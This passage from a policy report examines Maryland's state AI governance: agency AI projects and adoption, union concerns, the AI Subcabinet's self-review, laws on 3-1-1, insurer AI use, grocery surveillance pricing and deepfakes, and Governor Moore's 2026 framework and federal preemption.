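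Some of the other reported gains are forecasts. At the Department of the Environment, engineers from the technology company Percepta helped build a portal where people can find environmental site documents themselves. In its House briefing, DoIT (2026) projected that the portal would save about 300 staff hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time employees, and halve the number of public records requests. The governor's office forecast in May 2026 that an AI agent for finding vehicle repairs would save $1 million to $1.5 million a year. Shah said the environment department had already saved more than $400,000 by using Gemini instead of hiring a vendor for work on water infrastructure grant applications.

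Gemini has reached far more employees than any of these projects. Almost 43,000 people at 59 agencies had access by October 2025, and 12,500 of them were active users, according to Google Cloud's *Maryland and Google Public Sector Partner to Accelerate Statewide AI Adoption* (2025). These figures do not show whether the work improved. The tool came with the state's existing Google subscription at no extra charge, though Shah acknowledged that training and oversight cost money.

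In November 2025 Moore announced a broader partnership with Anthropic and Percepta, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. *Maryland Governor Wes Moore Announces Landmark AI Partnership*, from the governor's office, describes plans to give some state workers access to Claude and to speed up housing permits. The partners also plan a virtual assistant that would help residents find programs they may qualify for and apply for benefits. The assistant would probably need confidential personal data, which would make it high-risk under DoIT's policy.

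The state also won two grants worth more than $2.6 million over two years for AI in public benefits, according to the governor's office in *Maryland Secures AI Grants to Strengthen Delivery of Public Services*. In May 2026 it opened an AI Innovation Lab within DoIT. Agencies can test systems there in a controlled environment, and staff will try to break the lab's tools before deployment (red teaming), according to the governor's office in *Governor Moore Launches New AI Innovation Lab to Upscale AI Adoption*.

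### Staff and unions

Much of this work fell to Shah's AI enablement group, which had three people in January 2025 and was still defining its role. By October it had become the Office of AI Enablement. The governor's budget for fiscal 2027 proposed $2.1 million for AI innovation and ten contract positions shared between the AI unit and the Maryland Digital Service. Training moved slowly. The Data Academy, which the roadmap had planned for 2025, had 40 participants from eight agencies in February 2026 and was due to open fully that spring.

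The legislature's analysts asked for a report on the cost and timing of the state's AI plans and on how officials would measure success. DoIT agreed in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Operating Budget Response to Department of Legislative Services Analysis* (2026).

Michael Boyce succeeded Shah in June 2026 (GovTech, *Maryland's New AI Leader Will Support State Deployment*, 2026). He had led a team of 50 AI experts at the federal Department of Homeland Security. His duties in Maryland include coordinating the Subcabinet and revising the state's governing documents (Governor's office, *Governor Moore Announces Senior AI Advisor for State of Maryland*).

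Donna Edwards of the Maryland State and DC AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, told senators in February 2026 that agencies should engage with unions before adopting AI, to protect jobs and the quality of services. She also wanted labor and management to negotiate how AI affects duties, staffing and performance reviews. The roadmap included plans for meetings with labor leaders as part of the workforce study, but the Responsible AI Policy gives unions no role in intake. Moore's September 2026 framework also calls for giving workers a say in how AI is used.

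### The Subcabinet's report on itself

The Subcabinet's report on whether it should continue in its current form was due on 1 December 2025. The report, DoIT's *Sufficiency of the Governor's Artificial Intelligence Subcabinet and Evaluation of Potential Transition* (2025), was a short letter that came a day late. The Subcabinet found its structure "sufficient and effective" and advised against a separate department. It argued mainly that DoIT already had the technical, security and privacy staff the work required.

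The letter makes a reasonable case against duplicating offices but offers little evidence that the Subcabinet has been effective. It does not give the number of meetings, decisions or completed studies, or mention the late policy. For 2026 it promises more working groups and more use of outside experts. Savage, the Subcabinet's chair, signed the letter, so she was judging her own group and whether to move its work out of her own department.

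## Later Maryland AI laws and the governor's 2026 framework

The 2024 Act made DoIT and the AI Subcabinet central to state AI policy, but most of Maryland's other AI laws assign responsibilities to others, such as the university system, a consumer protection workgroup or the insurance commissioner. Several also regulate companies, which neither the order nor the 2024 Act does.

### AI in public services

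Two laws concern 3-1-1, the number people call for non-emergency help from government. According to the State of Maryland's *Legislation* page, the earlier one, Senate Bill 1068 and its House counterpart, required DoIT to evaluate the feasibility and cost of a statewide 3-1-1 portal that used AI, and to make the portal a priority if AI proved feasible.

Senate Bill 114 then created a Maryland 3-1-1 Oversight Board within the Maryland Information Network, which runs the state's 2-1-1 helpline for social services. The 3-1-1 program will use AI to answer some questions and route some calls in certain counties, and the law requires a plan to extend it to every county. The order and the 2024 Act do not bind local governments, so it is unclear whether an AI system in a county call center would have to go through DoIT's intake process or appear in its inventory.

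Counties have also argued against rules that would treat their systems like commercial ones. In March 2026, Conduit Street's *Sustainable AI Policy Must Balance Consumer Protection with Public Service Innovation* set out their objections to a chatbot bill. Counties use AI for 3-1-1 and for non-emergency calls to 9-1-1, and they expected the bill's transparency, reporting and data requirements to raise costs and slow new tools. They may be right about the paperwork, but a wrong answer from a county chatbot is as bad for a resident as one from a company's.

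Senate Bill 597 set up the Maryland Artificial Intelligence Partnership in the University System of Maryland to coordinate AI initiatives across the state. The bill also created a public service fellowship. The fellowship revives part of the order's plan for short state projects by outside experts, which the 2024 Act had dropped, but puts the universities in charge. If a condition is met, the partnership will also have an incubation lab to help state agencies. This lab could overlap with DoIT's AI Innovation Lab.

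A separate law, Senate Bill 720, in effect since 1 June 2026, requires local school systems to adopt AI policies. Conduit Street reported that a new statewide collaborative on AI in schools did not appear to have met by September. The collaborative's report is not due until December 2027, so most school systems will have written their first policies without its advice.

### Study and oversight

House Bill 956 created a Workgroup on Artificial Intelligence Implementation to study how companies use AI and what protection consumers need. The law (Maryland General Assembly, *Consumer Protection*, 2025) took effect on 1 July 2025 and expires on 30 June 2029. The workgroup can monitor and make recommendations, but it cannot make rules or demand records.

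The original bill required DoIT to staff the workgroup. The final law gives that task to a University of Maryland center on health and homeland security, and neither DoIT nor the Subcabinet has a seat on the workgroup. Yet the workgroup's subjects include the use of AI in decisions about government benefits, which the Subcabinet also oversees. The workgroup will have trouble studying those systems from public records because DoIT's published inventory contains no risk information.

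The legislature also changed the working group's membership. The first version of the bill gave most seats to business, health care and education. The final version has 33 seats and adds academics, civil rights and privacy groups, consumer advocates and people who work with a union technology institute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, welcomed these members in *Maryland Legislature Passes AI Working Group Bill After Incorporating Civil Society Feedback*, but warned that working groups do not protect anyone unless the state also passes rules.

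The workgroup started slowly, adopting its bylaws on 23 July 2026, three weeks after its first annual report was due, according to the minutes of the AI Workgroup (2026). At the time it had 20 members and no chairs, and was still waiting for appointments by the Senate president and the House speaker. Those two officers choose the consumer, privacy and labor members, so some of the seats EPIC had welcomed may have been empty. The minutes give July 2027 as the date of the next report.

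Under Senate Bill 294, the Maryland Cybersecurity Council, an existing advisory body, now considers security and privacy risks from AI and quantum computing, including deepfakes and automated fraud. The council also now elects its chair every two years. Previously, the attorney general automatically held the post. House Bill 956 calls on the workgroup to coordinate with the council but does not mention the Subcabinet, although the Subcabinet's members include the state's chief information security and privacy officers.

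### Rules for companies

Maryland regulates health insurers' use of AI more firmly than its own agencies' use. House Bill 820 covers utilization review, in which an insurer or its contractor decides whether treatment is medically necessary and so whether to pay for it. The law took effect on 1 October 2025 and applies to certain insurers, the companies that manage drug benefits and private review firms, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025).

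A company may not use AI as the sole basis for denying, delaying or changing care. A qualified health care provider must take part in any final decision against a patient, and the software must use that patient's medical history and records, not group data. Companies must track every quarter whether AI was used in adverse decisions, and the insurance commissioner may audit their tools.

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for surgery can insist that a clinician take part in the final decision, but the 2024 Act gives no equivalent right to a family that loses food assistance or other state benefits. DoIT's policy allows tools that decide who is eligible for benefits, subject to its rules for high-risk systems. A clinician might formally satisfy the insurance rule by spending only a few seconds approving each of the software's recommendations. The quarterly figures could help the commissioner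 spot this.

Maryland next addressed food prices, in the *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act*, House Bill 895 of 2026. Legislators introduced the bill at Moore's request. He signed it on 28 April, and it took effect on 1 October. It was more divisive than the 2024 Act. The House passed the final version by 100–31, according to the Maryland General Assembly's history of the bill.

For food exempt from sales tax, which is mostly groceries, the law bans "dynamic pricing" and the use of personal data to set a higher price, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services. It also restricts the use of data about legally protected groups. A discount based on someone's shopping history appears to remain legal, because the rule on personal data concerns higher prices.

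The law covers delivery services and stores of at least 15,000 square feet, according to the law firm Hunton's *Maryland Enacts First-of-Its-Kind Ban on Surveillance Pricing for Grocery Sales* (2026). The bill's successive titles show that legislators considered a broader measure on the pricing of consumer goods and services before settling on food. None of the titles mentions AI. The law regulates a way of setting prices, so a store cannot avoid it by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI.

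Other laws deal with deepfakes. Ungovr's *Maryland*, a tracker of AI legislation, lists a 2025 law that extends the crime of sharing intimate images without consent to images made with AI, and a 2026 law against using deepfakes for identity fraud. Both apply to individuals as well as companies. Two bills on chatbots, Senate Bill 827 and House Bill 952, did not pass before the 2026 session ended in April.

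### Moore's September 2026 framework

Moore returned to several of these subjects on 22 September 2026, when he published AI principles for the whole state. He argued that "Marylanders deserve guardrails that safeguard their rights, privacy, and dignity", according to Wood (2026) in *Moore proposes AI rules to protect Marylanders, wading into national debate*. The announcement from the Office of Governor Wes Moore, *Governor Moore Outlines AI Framework to Protect Marylanders*, covers how companies and others develop and deploy AI and how the state should regulate it. It also cites the absence of federal guardrails.

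The framework has three principles. The first is that Marylanders deserve protection from new threats to their rights and safety, and to the state's infrastructure, democracy, public services and economy. The second is that workers and their unions deserve a voice in how AI affects them, along with training and "real transition support". The third is that the state must protect children from exploitation and harm.

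The preamble to *Protecting Marylanders in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Governor Wes Moore, 2026) expresses more concern about AI than the 2024 order did. It warns that AI can secretly monitor workers, deny people care, make jobs less skilled and take away people's control over their own data and likeness. It also acknowledges that AI can improve public services and create opportunities.

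| Subject | The order (2024) | The framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose AI | Executive agencies' | Anyone's, including that of employers, shops and health care companies |
| Innovation | One of six principles | No separate principle |
| Bias | Agencies must act to reduce it | A threat from which residents deserve protection |
| Workers | AI training for state employees; a study of the workforce | A voice for workers and unions, training and help with changing jobs |
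| Children | No separate principle | Protection from harm, including from unsafe platforms and chatbots |
| Human control | Human oversight of agencies' AI | Human judgment "at the center of consequential decisions" |

Moore could bind state agencies by executive order in 2024, but a governor cannot impose most new duties on private companies that way. To turn the framework into law, he might ask legislators to introduce a bill for him, as he did with the food-pricing law. Chatbot legislation will likely be harder to pass. The framework calls for protecting children from unsafe chatbots five months after the legislature let two chatbot bills die, and counties had already asked for changes to protect their own systems. The next regular session opens in January 2027.

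The principle on workers is close to what unions had asked for. In February, Donna Edwards of the state AFL-CIO told senators that policymakers' choices would determine whether AI expanded opportunity or worsened inequality, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *DoIT Briefing Materials* (2026). She asked for guardrails and strong worker protections.

Moore gave his vague answer about displaced workers on 4 September, less than three weeks before the announcement. He named no threshold for state intervention and no goal for limiting job losses, WBFF reported. His office did not reply when the station asked whether he could guarantee that residents would not lose their jobs because of the state's push into AI.

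WBFF found that the state had put $4 million into workforce programs tied to AI and other new technologies. In July the state also awarded $1.23 million to organizations that expected to train nearly 600 people, or a little over $2,000 per person. That may pay for a short course, but it would not support someone through a long period without work. The program is also small compared with the state's preliminary estimate of the number of workers in occupations exposed to automation.

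### The governors' group and federal law

Nine days after the framework, Moore announced he was forming a bipartisan group of governors to respond to the dangers of AI. He chairs the National Governors Association, and his co-chair, Republican Mike Braun of Indiana, agreed to work with him on an AI framework. Moore blamed the White House and Congress for failing to act and argued that governors "cannot just sit on our hands", according to *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

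President Donald Trump had met AI executives that week and signed a voluntary accord with them that includes internal and external reviews. He called it "morally binding". Moore called the meeting a "billionaire boys club" and questioned whether anyone there had argued for more transparency or regulation. Congress had left Washington until after the November elections without passing a response.

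A state can set rules for its own agencies and for companies that do business there, but it has little power over models trained elsewhere, and Congress could override its laws. In May 2025 Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, joined 40 attorneys general in opposing a House proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Joins Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025) described the proposal as covering any state law or regulation that addressed AI or automated decisions. On that reading, it could have applied to parts of the 2024 Act as well as to rules for companies. The Senate rejected the proposal that July, according to Government Technology.

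Trump returned to the idea in an executive order in December 2025. He asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflicted with his policy, but told them to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety and on state governments' own purchasing and use of AI. Such a law would leave Moore's 2024 order, most of the 2024 Act and much of what the framework proposes for children unaffected. The exemptions would not cover the insurance and food-pricing laws or new rules on how private employers use AI.

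### Where the order stands

Moore does not appear to have amended or rescinded the 2024 order. The State of Maryland's *Using AI Responsibly* page still describes it as the baseline for the state's AI policies, and Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers published in May, begins its account of the state's public-sector rules with the order. The framework did not replace the order, and the governor's website lists it as a set of principles, separately from his executive orders. Moore signed a new order in September 2026, but it dealt with data centers, according to the Office of Governor Wes Moore's *Governor Moore Signs Executive Order Codifying Responsible Data Center Development Framework* (2026).

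Even so, Moore told the Associated Press in October that elements of the 2024 order were "antiquated now", and that operations might change but his values would not. The AP's report does not identify the elements he meant. The most likely candidates are the instructions to plan and explore, since the 2024 Act and DoIT's policy have replaced many of them with firmer rules. The six principles, which the legislature left out of the Act, are closer to what he called his values.

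The governor could update the order without waiting for the legislature. For example, he could probably require agencies to consult unions before they adopt AI, under the same power that Governor Glendening used to grant bargaining rights.
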